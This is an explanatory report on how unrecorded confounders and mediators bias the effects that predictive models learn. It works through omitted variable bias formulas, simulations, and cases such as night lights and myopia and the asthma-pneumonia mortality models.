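# Unseen Confounders and the Effects That Predictive Models Learn from Incomplete Data

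## What is an unseen confounder, and what is a learned effect?

A predictive model estimates an outcome from recorded facts about a case, called inputs. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's risk of death from age and blood pressure. People also use such models to learn how much each input matters, but they can be misled when an unrecorded variable affects both an input and the outcome. Statisticians use the term confounder for any variable that affects both, and call it unseen or hidden if it is not among the model's inputs. The model's estimate of the recorded input's effect then includes part of the hidden confounder's effect.

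Research on night lights and children's eyesight gives an everyday example. In May 1999, a team in Philadelphia published data on 479 children aged 2 to 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Night Lights Linked to Babies’ Nearsightedness*, 10% of the children who had slept in darkness before the age of two became short-sighted, compared with 34% of those who had slept with a night light and 55% of those who had slept with a lamp or overhead light on. Critics objected that the reported data did not include the parents' eyesight, although short-sightedness runs strongly in families.

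Two other teams looked for the same link a year later and did not find it. Seppa (2000) reported in *Myopia link to night lights doubted* that in the larger study, of 1,220 children, 17% to 22% were short-sighted whatever the lighting. Both teams did find that short-sighted parents were more likely to leave a light on. Karla Zadnik, who worked on the larger study, suggested that the first result may have arisen because "myopic parents produce myopic children and use night lights."

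That explanation is plausible, but nobody had proved it. The Philadelphia team said that its limited data on parents' vision did not change the result. It also suggested that the publicity might have led parents in the later studies to under-report night lights. If parents' eyesight affects both their use of night lights and their child's eyesight, the later studies should also have shown some raw association between the two, unless the two links were weak. The National Eye Institute's *Myopia Development and Nighttime Light Exposure in Infancy* (2000) deferred a full evaluation until more detailed reports were out. The case therefore illustrates how a hidden common cause would work, but it is not a settled example of one.

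### Confounders, mediators, colliders and proxies

A causal graph has one point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. In Zadnik's account, the graph has three points: the parents' short-sightedness, the night light and the child's short-sightedness. Arrows run from the parents' short-sightedness to the other two. No arrow joins the night light to the child's short-sightedness, but the two are still correlated in the data.

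Let X be the input of interest and Y the outcome. Four kinds of variable differ by their arrows:

- A confounder has arrows, direct or through other variables, into both X and Y: X ← U → Y.
- A mediator lies on the causal path from X to Y: X → M → Y. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) has an example from graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44% of men and about 35% of women got in. Four of the six largest departments nevertheless admitted women at the higher rate. In one plausible graph, gender influences the choice of department, and the department influences the chance of admission.
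- A collider receives arrows from both sides: X → C ← Y. It creates no association by itself, but selecting cases by it does. Two unrelated diseases that each put people in hospital become negatively correlated among hospital patients.
- A proxy is a measured variable that carries imperfect information about an unmeasured one, usually because the unmeasured one affects it: U → W. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, give the CD4 count of HIV patients, an error-prone snapshot of the state of the immune system. Doctors have used the count to decide whom to treat, so this proxy also has an arrow into the treatment.

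Some definitions of a confounder don't require it to be a common cause. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) compares several formal definitions, which can classify variables differently even in small graphs. In the graph X ← U → V → Y, both U and V are confounders if a confounder is any earlier variable that blocks the non-causal path. If a confounder must belong to every minimal set of variables that removes the bias, neither counts, because controlling for either one is enough. The graph would then have confounding but no confounder. The rest of this report uses the common-cause definition, which avoids that problem.

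### A missing column is different from missing entries

"Incomplete data" can mean two things. The first is that a variable is recorded but some of its values are missing. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, describe a school study of age, gender and obesity in which some pupils do not reveal their weight. In their table of seven pupils, two obesity values are missing, and an analyst may be able to infer a good deal about them from the other five. If only age affects whether a pupil answers, the analyst can recover the full joint distribution of the three variables by using the pupils who did answer within each age group. The problem is harder if obese pupils withhold their weight because they are obese.

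A hidden confounder has no column in the data at all. The analyst has no recorded values from which to estimate the missing ones, and may not know that the variable exists. A column for parents' eyesight would have gaps if some families had skipped the question, but the problem here arises when no one asked it.

### Seeing a value and setting it

E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among the cases where X has the value x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome if someone set X to x in every case and left everything else to run as before. On the graph, setting X deletes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. The arrows into X are deleted because its usual causes no longer determine its value. The causal effect of X on Y is the change in E[Y | do(X = x)] as x changes.

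*Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates the difference between a learned effect and a causal effect with an invented population. Half the people exercise, and none of them is overweight or has heart disease. In the other half, each condition affects one person in three, independently of the other. Everyone who is overweight is therefore a non-exerciser, and a third of them have heart disease. Among people who are not overweight, the rate is 2/15, or about 13%. A model with weight as its only input would learn a difference of 20 percentage points. But weight does not cause heart disease in this population, so its causal effect is zero, and the overall rate would stay at one in six whether everyone or no one were made overweight.

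X can even predict Y perfectly without affecting it. In an example from *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026), X and Y are both exact copies of a hidden variable U, which equals 1 with probability p. Y is 1 in every case where X is 1, so the average of Y across those cases is 1. But setting X to 1 doesn't change Y, so its average remains p.

Measured variables can sometimes close the gap. Let Z stand for a set of them. The adjustment formula takes the average outcome at X = x within each slice of cases that share a value of Z, then weights the slices by their size in the whole population:

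E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The ordinary average uses the same slices with different weights:

E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x)

So when the first formula holds, the distortion comes entirely from the weights, because cases with X = x are an unrepresentative mix of the slices. In the invented population, for example, none of the overweight people exercise.

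The adjustment formula holds under these conditions:

1. Z blocks every back-door path, meaning every route between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.
2. Z contains nothing that X affects.
3. Every value of X under comparison occurs in every slice of Z.
4. Each case's recorded outcome is the one that setting X to its actual value would have produced.

The exercise example fails the third condition. Among people who do not exercise, those who are overweight and those who are not have heart disease at the same rate, which correctly suggests that weight has no effect. Among people who exercise, nobody is overweight, so there are no overweight exercisers to compare with the others. Only someone who knows the rules behind the population can say that weight has no effect among exercisers either.

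The first condition is the one that matters for hidden confounders. An unseen common cause does not always break it. In X ← U → V → Y, an analyst who has measured V can control for it and does not need to measure U. If U also has a direct arrow into Y, controlling for V is no longer enough. The analyst cannot determine from the data alone which graph is right. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues call the assumption that the measured variables suffice "inherently untestable" without some further untestable assumption, and according to *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) it is "rarely guaranteed in practice."

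Controlling for every variable in the dataset is no substitute, because of the second condition. The blog post *Are predictive models enough?* cites a study of heart disease and perfluoroalkyl compounds, a group of industrial chemicals. The study adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight. The chemicals could plausibly lead to heart disease by changing any of these four, so adjusting for them can remove part of the effect being studied.

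### Four ways to read a learned effect

A model that predicts an average outcome from X and the other inputs Z approximates E[Y | X = x, Z = z]. Its learned effect for X is the change in the prediction when X changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Analysts read it in four main forms:

- A regression coefficient is the amount by which a linear model's prediction rises when X rises by one unit.
- A shape function is the curve for X in an additive model, whose prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each input (sometimes after a transformation such as the log-odds). The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes, builds these curves from decision trees, training on one input at a time in rotation.
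- A partial dependence curve works for any model. The analyst sets X to x in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each value of x.
- A SHAP value is the share of one prediction that a rule from game theory assigns to X. Plotted against X for many cases, SHAP values also trace out a pattern.

In a linear model without interactions, all four carry the same information. If the coefficient is b, the shape function and the partial dependence curve are straight lines with slope b. The SHAP value, in the common version that treats the inputs as independent, is b times the difference between X and its average.

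Partial dependence resembles an experiment most closely, because the analyst sets X to a chosen value for everyone in the model's input table. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that its formula is the same as the adjustment formula, with all the other inputs in the role of Z. If the model predicts well and those inputs meet the conditions above, the curve estimates a causal effect. It does not if a back-door path through a hidden confounder is open, because changing X in the table leaves the model fitted to data in which X and the confounder were related.

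The other three forms have the same limitation. According to *Causal SHAP* (2025), SHAP shows the correlations a model has learned but does not account for causal relationships among its inputs. The size of the error depends on how strongly the hidden variable is related to X and to Y.

### Predicting an outcome and deciding what to change

The model can still predict Y well. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues distinguish prediction tasks from causal tasks in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In a prediction task, the model only has to come close to Y in data like its training data. In a causal task, the goal is to find out how changing X would affect Y.

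Suppose the 1999 night-light figures held for some town. A clinic choosing which children to call in for an eye test could sensibly ask about night lights, because children who slept with a lamp on would be short-sighted far more often, whatever the reason. A parent deciding whether to switch the lamp off needs to know the reason. If the parents' eyesight explains the association, switching it off will not change the child's risk of short-sightedness. In Zhao and Hastie's even plainer example, a teacher can estimate from a grade how many hours a student worked, but adding points to the grade will not add hours of study. Similarly, a software firm whose bug-reporting customers tend to renew should not expect to gain renewals by adding bugs to its product.

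Prediction also assumes that people will keep behaving as they did, which is a weaker causal requirement. If short-sighted parents read the headlines and switched off the lamps, the lamp would no longer indicate the parents' eyesight, and the clinic's model would predict less accurately.

### An unrecorded treatment is a mediator

Some missing variables distort a learned effect without being confounders. Doctors often treat a patient because of a condition that is recorded in the data, but the treatment is not recorded. For example, one hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and its data included the asthma but not the intensive care. The condition causes the treatment, which affects the outcome, so the treatment is a mediator. The condition usually also affects the outcome directly.

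The resulting curve can look just like one distorted by a hidden confounder, and a dangerous condition may even appear protective. But if nothing confounds the relationship, the learned effect is the true total causal effect of having the condition under current medical practice. A doctor who wants to know how the patient would fare without treatment needs a different number. Recording the treatment would let a model separate the condition's direct effect from its effect through treatment, provided that no hidden variable affects both the treatment and the outcome.

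The labels also depend on the question. If the question is what the treatment does, the patient's condition is a confounder because it affects both who gets treated and who recovers.

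## How much of a missing variable's effect does a model give to a measured predictor?

For a linear model, the error has an exact formula. Suppose the outcome follows

Y = bX + cU + noise

where X is the recorded input, U is the hidden confounder, and the noise is uncorrelated with both. If someone raises X by one unit, U stays where it is and Y rises by b, so b is the causal effect of X. An analyst with no column for U can only fit a line to Y using X. The slope of that line is

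b + c · Cov(U, X) / Var(X)

Var(X), the variance, measures how widely X spreads around its mean. Cov(U, X), the covariance, is positive if U and X tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The second term is the omitted variable bias.

### Deriving the formula

Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, picks the slope with the smallest average squared error. When X is the only input, that slope is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). The rest is substitution:

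1. Write out Y, so that Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, bX + cU + noise).
2. Split the covariance over the sum: b · Var(X) + c · Cov(X, U) + Cov(X, noise).
3. Drop the last term, which is zero because the noise is uncorrelated with X.
4. Divide by Var(X), which leaves b + c · Cov(U, X) / Var(X).

The ratio Cov(U, X) / Var(X) is the slope, d, from a linear regression of U on X. The bias is c · d, where c is the amount Y changes per unit of U and d is the average difference in U between cases whose X differs by one unit.

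Statisticians call this Cochran's formula. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), David Cox credited it to a 1938 paper by Cochran, who had credited Fisher. Econometricians call it the omitted variable bias formula, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes. They call the regression that includes U the long regression and the one that omits it the short regression.

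The formula also holds exactly within any single dataset. If an analyst fits the long regression, the short regression and the regression of U on X by least squares, the short slope equals the long slope plus the product. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever process produced the data and whichever variable causes the other. If the missing variable is a mediator instead of a confounder, the product is a real part of X's effect, not a bias.

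### A small example with a known answer

Let U be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = U + E

Y = X + 2U + noise

where E and the noise are independent of U and of each other, and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1. The variance of X is 2, because U and E contribute 1 each, and the covariance of U and X is 1. So d is 1/2, and a model without U learns a slope of 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2, twice the true effect.

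Raising U by one unit raises X by a full unit, but d is only a half because it measures how much the average U changes with each unit of X. A high X may come from a high U or a high E, and here the two are equally likely sources. Cases with X = 2 therefore have an average U of 1. Their average outcome is 2 from X itself plus 2 from U, or 4, which lies on the line with slope 2.

U raises Y by 3 units in total, 2 directly and 1 by raising X. The part that passes through X is a real effect of X and causes no bias. X predicts half of the variation in Y that comes directly from U, and the model attributes that half to X. The other half remains in the model's errors.

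The share depends on how much X varies independently of U. If E had variance 9 instead of 1, d would be 1/10 and the learned slope would be 1.2. If E had no variance, X would be a copy of U, the slope would be 3, and no analysis of X and Y could separate the two effects.

### The sign of the bias, and when it is zero

The bias is positive if c and the covariance have the same sign. In the example, U raises both X and Y, so leaving it out exaggerates the effect of X. The bias is negative if the signs differ. When doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, severity raises the chance of treatment and lowers the chance of recovery, so a model without severity will underestimate the drug's benefit.

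A negative bias can hide an effect or reverse it. If U's coefficient in the example were −2 instead of 2, the learned slope would be 0. If it were −4, the slope would be −1, although raising X by 1 would still raise Y by 1. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Linear Model and Extensions* illustrates it with simulated data in which Y rises with X within each of two groups but falls with X in the pooled data.

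The bias from one missing variable is zero in two cases. If c is 0, U has no effect on Y except through X. If the covariance is 0, X carries no linear information about U, and U only adds to the model's errors. A randomised experiment makes the covariance zero on average, because when a coin toss decides X, every other cause of Y is unrelated to X on average, including causes nobody has thought of. Outside an experiment, several variables may be missing. Each adds its own product to the slope, and the products would cancel only by luck.

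### College degrees and wages

A larger example comes from the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*. Its code simulates 10,000 people and sets each person's hourly wage as follows:

wage = 2.0 × degree + 5.0 × ability + 0.2 × years of experience + 1.0 × parent's hourly wage + noise

Ability also helps people get a degree. A person has a degree if 9 × ability + 0.02 × parent's wage + a random draw exceeds 0.7.

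A linear regression on all four inputs recovers the true coefficients. Its R², the share of wage variation it accounts for, is 0.975 on people the model has not seen. Without ability as an input, R² falls only to 0.968. The page plots the new coefficient on a degree without printing it, but its value can be calculated from the code.

When a model has other inputs, d is the slope on X in a regression of U on all the inputs. For a yes-or-no input such as a degree, *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that d is the difference in average U between the two groups, after adjustment for the other inputs. Adjustment hardly changes d here, because experience is unrelated to having a degree and the parent's wage is only weakly related to it. The roughly 38% of simulated people with a degree have an average ability of about 0.12, compared with −0.07 for everyone else. Using unrounded averages, the difference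 is about 0.194. Each unit of ability adds 5.0 to wages, so the bias is about 0.97, which raises the coefficient on a degree from 2.0 to about 3.0.

The coefficient is therefore wrong by nearly half, while R² falls by less than one percentage point. R² barely changes because the parent's wage, which both models include, accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in wages. The unexplained variance rises by a third, from 1 to about 1.34, but the total variance is about 44. An analyst without data on ability could not see even this small drop, because measuring it requires fitting the model that includes ability.

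### The same bias in nonlinear models

Many predictive models fit curves instead of straight lines, and scikit-learn warns that the bias can affect any type of model. A theorem by Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, gives its exact form when the effects of X and the omitted variable add up. They call that variable Z; in the notation used so far, their assumption is

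E[Y | X, U] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_U(U)

Here f_X and f_U can be functions of any shape, each with an average of zero, and X can be a single number or a whole image. Among all models that use X alone, the one with the smallest mean squared error predicts β₀ plus

f_X(X) + E[f_U(U) | X]

The second term is the average direct contribution of U among cases with that value of X. It is the part of U's effect that X can predict.

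The proof has two steps. First, let m(X) be E[Y | X], the average outcome at each value of X, and let g(X) be any other prediction. The mean squared error of g is

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²]

The cross term is zero because, at each value of X, Y − m(X) averages zero and m(X) − g(X) is constant. The first term on the right does not depend on g, and the second is smallest when g equals m, so the best model predicts m(X).

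Second, averaging Y over cases with the same X is the same as averaging E[Y | X, U] over the values of U that occur among those cases. By the assumption, this average is β₀ + f_X(X) + E[f_U(U) | X].

The linear formula is a special case. In the small example, f_U(U) is 2U and the average U at X = x is x/2, so the second term is x. The best possible model of any kind therefore learns x + x = 2x, the same function as the straight line.

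This bias is the weighting error described in the previous section, with U as the variable that defines the slices. If X and U interact, the result no longer splits into two separate terms, but the model still averages over the wrong mix of cases.

Zero covariance between X and U is not enough to prevent bias in a flexible model. Suppose U determines how far X lies from zero but not on which side, so that U = X² − 1, and let X be symmetric around zero with variance 1. X and U are then uncorrelated, and a straight line has the correct slope b. A flexible model learns bX + c(X² − 1), where the curved term is entirely due to U. A flexible model is unbiased only if the average of f_U(U) is the same at every value of X, which independence of X and U guarantees.

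Models of yes-or-no outcomes usually add up effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that the bias carries over to that scale, and their simulations with binary outcomes agree. But on that scale a missing variable can change the coefficient even if it is independent of X. Suppose X raises the log-odds from −1 to 1, and an independent U adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The average chance of the outcome then rises from 39% to 61%, and a model without U gives a coefficient of about 0.9 instead of 2. A randomised experiment would find the same 39% and 61%, so this is not confounding. The coefficient is smaller because it describes a population with mixed values of U instead of comparing people with the same U.

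### A simulation with images

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested the theorem on a small neural network that predicts a number from an image. Each simulated image has three stripes of varying brightness. The omitted variable, drawn at random between 0 and 1, supplies half the brightness of the left and centre stripes. Independent random draws supply the other halves and all of the right stripe's brightness. The outcome is the sum of the centre stripe's brightness, the right stripe's brightness, β times the omitted variable, and noise. The left stripe has no effect on the outcome.

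The researchers varied β and used samples of 400 to 25,600 images, with 50 independent datasets for each setting. They compared the effect the network learned for each test image with the true effect of the stripes. When they gave the network only the images, the variance of its estimates (their scatter from one dataset to the next) shrank as the sample grew, but the bias did not, and it was larger for larger values of β. When they added the omitted variable to the network's last layer as a control, both the variance and the bias fell towards zero for every value of β.

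In a further test, the bias in the learned image effect grew with the sample size. The researchers gave the omitted variable a wave-shaped effect on the outcome but let the model control only for a straight-line effect, which left part of the confounding uncontrolled. The bias grew because, with more data, the network became better at inferring this uncontrolled part from the stripes.

These are clean simulations with the confounding built in. They confirm that a trained network behaves as the theorem predicts for an ideal one, but they cannot show how large the bias is in real images. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) also traces a similar bias in language models to facts about a text that the model cannot observe, such as who wrote it.

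### Why data, flexibility and accuracy do not remove it

More data brings a model closer to E[Y | X], which already contains the bias, so a larger sample makes the wrong estimate more precise. In the small example, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is about 2 ± 0.24 with 100 cases and about 2 ± 0.02 with 10,000. Both intervals will usually exclude the true effect of 1.

A more flexible model has the same limit, because it can match the shape of E[Y | X] more closely than a straight line can, including any shape that comes from U. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist, 2026) makes this point about boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. Boosting predicts tabular data very accurately, but its flexibility also lets it fit patterns that come from hidden confounders.

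A test score does not reveal the error either, because the test cases normally come from the same population as the training cases, so X and U are related in the same way in both. The table compares two models for the small example, one with the causal slope and one with the learned slope. The last column is for the case where X is assigned at random with the same variance as before, so that it is no longer related to U.

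| Slope on X | Mean squared error on new cases from the same population | Mean squared error when someone assigns X at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal effect) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 (learned effect) | 3 | 7 |

An analyst who chose between these models by test score would pick the biased one, which would be the right choice for prediction. The causal slope predicts ordinary cases less accurately because it ignores the information X carries about U, but it predicts more accurately than the biased slope once X no longer carries that information.

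*Long Story Short* (2021), which extends the bias formula to machine-learning models, notes that the range of possible bias is narrower when the recorded inputs explain more of the outcome. That range can still be wide, as the wage data show.

Better prediction helps when the confounders are in the data but are hard to model. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, simulated a treatment whose effect they knew, with four confounders. In the harder simulation, the models received only distorted versions of the confounders, which were related to the treatment and the outcome in complicated ways. With 5,000 cases, the estimate based on ordinary regressions was off by about 28% to 30%. The estimate based on TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables, was off by less than 2%. But the researchers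 had designed the simulation so that the recorded columns contained enough information to remove the confounding. TabPFN could use more of that information than a simple regression could, but no method can adjust for a confounder if the recorded columns contain no information about it.

Researchers can seldom check an estimate from real data, because they don't know the true effect. Young and Dillon (2026) were able to do so in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of one group of computers, while users in a similar group could choose to turn it on themselves. The researchers tried to recover the experiment's results from the data on voluntary users, adjusting for many characteristics of the devices and how people used them.

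Carefully tuned machine-learning methods recovered the experimental result for a general measure of performance. Without the tuning, some were as far off as a raw comparison of adopters with everyone else. Even the best methods overestimated the feature's effect on the outcome it was meant to change. They estimated that the feature made that outcome 54% less likely, compared with 43% in the experiment.

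Young and Dillon suggest that they may be missing important confounders. The recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variation in that outcome, which fits their suggestion but does not prove it. The two estimates could also differ because they describe different mixes of computers, since the researchers dropped devices that were almost certain to adopt the feature or almost certain not to. That seems less likely to be the full explanation, because the estimates from voluntary users differed from the experimental estimates in the same way in every subgroup the researchers examined.

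### How the bias spreads over several inputs

With several inputs, each coefficient has its own bias. Nava and colleagues give the full set as

Σ_X⁻¹ · Cov(X, hidden part)

where X is now the list of inputs, Σ_X is the table of their variances and covariances, and the hidden part is U's direct contribution to Y. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ_X does the same job as dividing by Var(X) when there is only one input. The result is the set of coefficients from a regression of the hidden part on all the inputs together. An input can therefore receive a share of U's effect whether or not it has any effect of its own.

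The striped images show this clearly. The left and centre stripes carry equal amounts of information about the omitted variable, so the best linear fit divides the bias equally between them, and each receives two-thirds of β. If β is 1, the coefficients are as follows:

| Stripe | True effect | Effect in the best linear fit without the omitted variable |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.67 |
| Centre | 1 | 1.67 |
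| Right | 1 | 1 |

The left stripe appears to have an effect two-thirds as large as the right stripe's, although changing the left stripe's brightness would not change the outcome. If β is 4 instead, the left stripe's coefficient is about 2.67, and it looks far more important than the right stripe. The right stripe keeps its correct coefficient because it is unrelated to the omitted variable and to the other two stripes.

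An input that is unrelated to U can still pick up a bias if it is related to X. Suppose that in the small example the analyst also records E, the part of X that has nothing to do with U. E affects Y only by changing X, so with X in the model its coefficient should be 0. But X − E is exactly U, so a model with both inputs can work out the hidden variable. It learns

Y = 3X − 2E

With E in the model, the coefficient on X rises from 2 to 3, further from the true value of 1, and E has a coefficient of −2. Yet the mean squared error drops from 3 to 1, as low as it would be if U were in the data. Among cases with the same E, all differences in X come from U, so the coefficient on X now includes all of U's direct effect. Even a variable that captured half the variance of E would raise the coefficient on X to about 2.3.

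The wage simulation contains a small version of this effect. The parent's wage is unrelated to ability, but it slightly raises the chance of a degree. Among people with a degree, those with lower-paid parents therefore have slightly higher ability on average, and the same is true among people without one. When the model omits ability, the coefficient on the parent's wage falls from 1.0 to about 0.996. The shift is tiny only because parents' wages have little influence on degrees.

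## What does the distortion look like in a model's explanation?

A plot of what the model has learned can sometimes reveal the bias, which a test score cannot. Someone who knows the subject may notice a problem if a hidden variable reverses an effect or puts a sharp step in a curve, but the plot will look normal if the variable only makes a plausible effect larger.

### A simulated subscription business

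The example of the software firm whose bug-reporting customers tend to renew comes from a simulation by Dillon and colleagues at Microsoft. Their code creates 10,000 customers and randomly draws whether each one renews. The analyst has eight inputs: the customer's discount, ad spending, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, interactions, sales calls and the regional economy. How much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into also affect renewal, but neither is in the data.

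Because the code is public, anyone can work out the true effects. On the log-odds scale they are as follows:

- One extra unit of product need, which is about one standard deviation, directly adds 1.26.
- A discount that is ten percentage points larger adds 0.035.
- Each bug the customer runs into subtracts 0.0175.
- Reporting a bug adds nothing, and neither does ad spending.

Product need also directly affects three of the recorded inputs: discounts, monthly usage and bugs reported. The sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they report a larger share of the bugs they find.

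The researchers trained XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees, on the eight inputs and plotted the SHAP values. In the plots, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts are less likely to. Both patterns help forecast revenue, but they are wrong as guides for deciding what to do.

The bias formula roughly explains why the discount effect reverses. In the simulated data, a discount that is ten points larger comes with a product need that is about 0.65 units lower. The lower need reduces the log-odds of renewal by about 0.8, while the larger discount raises them by 0.035. This calculation ignores the other inputs and the complications of the log-odds scale, but the hidden variable's effect is clearly much larger than the discount's. The effect of bugs is also small by comparison, since a customer would have to run into 72 of them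 to cancel out one extra unit of product need.

Ad spending also appears to help, for a different reason. The firm spends more on customers who use the product heavily or upgraded recently. Usage and upgrade time are in the data, so a perfect predictor would give ad spending no effect. But XGBoost's training favours simple models, and the model uses ad spending because it combines information about usage and upgrade time in one column.

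The three most important inputs by SHAP value were the discount, ad spending and bugs reported. Two of these have no effect on renewal, and the third has a small effect in the opposite direction to the one the model shows. The model got the effect of the economy about right, because the economy is unrelated to the other inputs and to the hidden variables.

### Double machine learning fixes one error but not the other

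Double machine learning is a method for estimating the effect of one input while adjusting for recorded confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the input of interest from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, then estimate how the leftover part of the outcome changes with the leftover part of the input.

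The small example from the previous section shows why this works. Suppose the analyst has recorded U. The best prediction of X from U is U itself, and subtracting it from X leaves E. The outcome Y equals 3U + E + noise, so the best prediction of Y from U is 3U, and subtracting it from Y leaves E + noise. The slope of E + noise on E is 1, the causal effect. If the analyst has not recorded U, they cannot subtract these predictions, and the slope is 2 as before.

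Dillon and colleagues applied the method to ad spending, using the other seven inputs as controls, and correctly found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85). When they applied it to discounts in the same way, they estimated a large negative effect. The models in the first two steps could not subtract the influence of product need, because it was not among the controls.

There was little sign of this in the recorded data. The researchers grouped the inputs by how much their information about renewal overlaps. Ad spending overlapped heavily with usage and upgrade time, which would lead an analyst to check it. Discounts and bug reports looked fairly independent of the other inputs.

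The researchers suggest that controlling for an input is generally safer when an analyst is unsure about it. This can fail when there is a hidden confounder. If the analyst in the small example controls for E, double machine learning gives a slope of 3, which is even further from the truth than 2. For discounts, it is more reliable to randomise them or find a rule that comes close to randomising them, such as a discount that starts at a fixed level of revenue.

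### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical case dates from the mid-1990s and is described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Several institutions were testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a program that learned simple rules produced one linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

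Doctors on the project consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. They explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The team decided that the neural networks were too risky to use because they had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk but had a coefficient they could correct by hand.

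Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 inputs for 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They fitted an additive model with a few terms for pairs of inputs and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The additive model was the most accurate of the three, and people could read it. Asthma lowered its predicted risk of death too, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

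After adjustment for the other inputs, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*).

If the doctors were right, the unrecorded intensive care is a mediator, not a confounder, and the learned effect is a true causal effect under the care these hospitals gave. By contrast, a larger discount never made any simulated customer less likely to renew.

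The asthma effect was dangerous because the model was meant to help hospitals decide whom to admit. A hospital that used it might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had made their risk low.

The doctors' explanation is plausible, but the dataset can't be used to check it because it has no column for intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, Caruana recalls that the doctors said only that this was probably what happened. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which would be another mediator. Selection could also contribute, since the data cover only hospital patients. If hospitals admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia than other people, the asthma patients would have been less ill from the start.

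### Jumps and bends at treatment thresholds

Treatment can make the learned effect of a yes-or-no input, such as asthma, too high or too low. For a numerical input, the model learns a curve, and treatment can also change its shape. Suppose the untreated risk of death is 5% times the level of some substance in the blood, and treatment halves the risk. If doctors treat everyone at level 4 or above and nobody below it, the observed risk climbs to 20% just below level 4 and drops to 10% at level 4. If the share of patients treated instead rises steadily from none at level 3 to all at level 5, the observed risk peaks at about 15% near level 3.5, falls to 12.5% at level 5 and then rises again. In both cases the observed risk falls over part of the range, even though the illness gets steadily worse as the level rises.

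Lengerich and colleagues looked for such shapes in the pneumonia data and in three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients at one hospital. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations and span three decades. They fitted explainable boosting machines, whose trees can produce sudden steps that smoother models miss, and then searched the curves automatically for jumps and bends. To find jumps, they compared the fit of the stepped curve with the fit of a version that had a straight slope in place of the step. To find bends, they looked for points where the curve changes direction. They kept only bends where risk peaks in the middle, because a dip in the middle usually marks a healthy range.

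Several of the patterns line up with treatment thresholds:

- **Creatinine.** The blood level of this waste product rises when the kidneys fail. In the latest MIMIC data, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, jumped at 3 and again at 6.
- **Sodium.** In all three versions, risk rose above the healthy range but started to fall at 150 mEq/L. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150.
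- **Blood urea nitrogen.** This is another marker of kidney trouble. In the pneumonia data, risk rose quickly between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stayed level up to 80.
- **Age.** In the oldest MIMIC data, risk jumped at 50, 55 and 60. Those jumps later faded, but risk still rose at 80 in all three versions.

The treatment records in the latest MIMIC data make the explanation more convincing for creatinine and sodium than for asthma, but they show only that treatment and risk change at similar levels. A patient on long-term dialysis, for example, can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill. If many of the patients with the highest levels were like this, part of the bend would be due to confounding by a hidden difference between patients.

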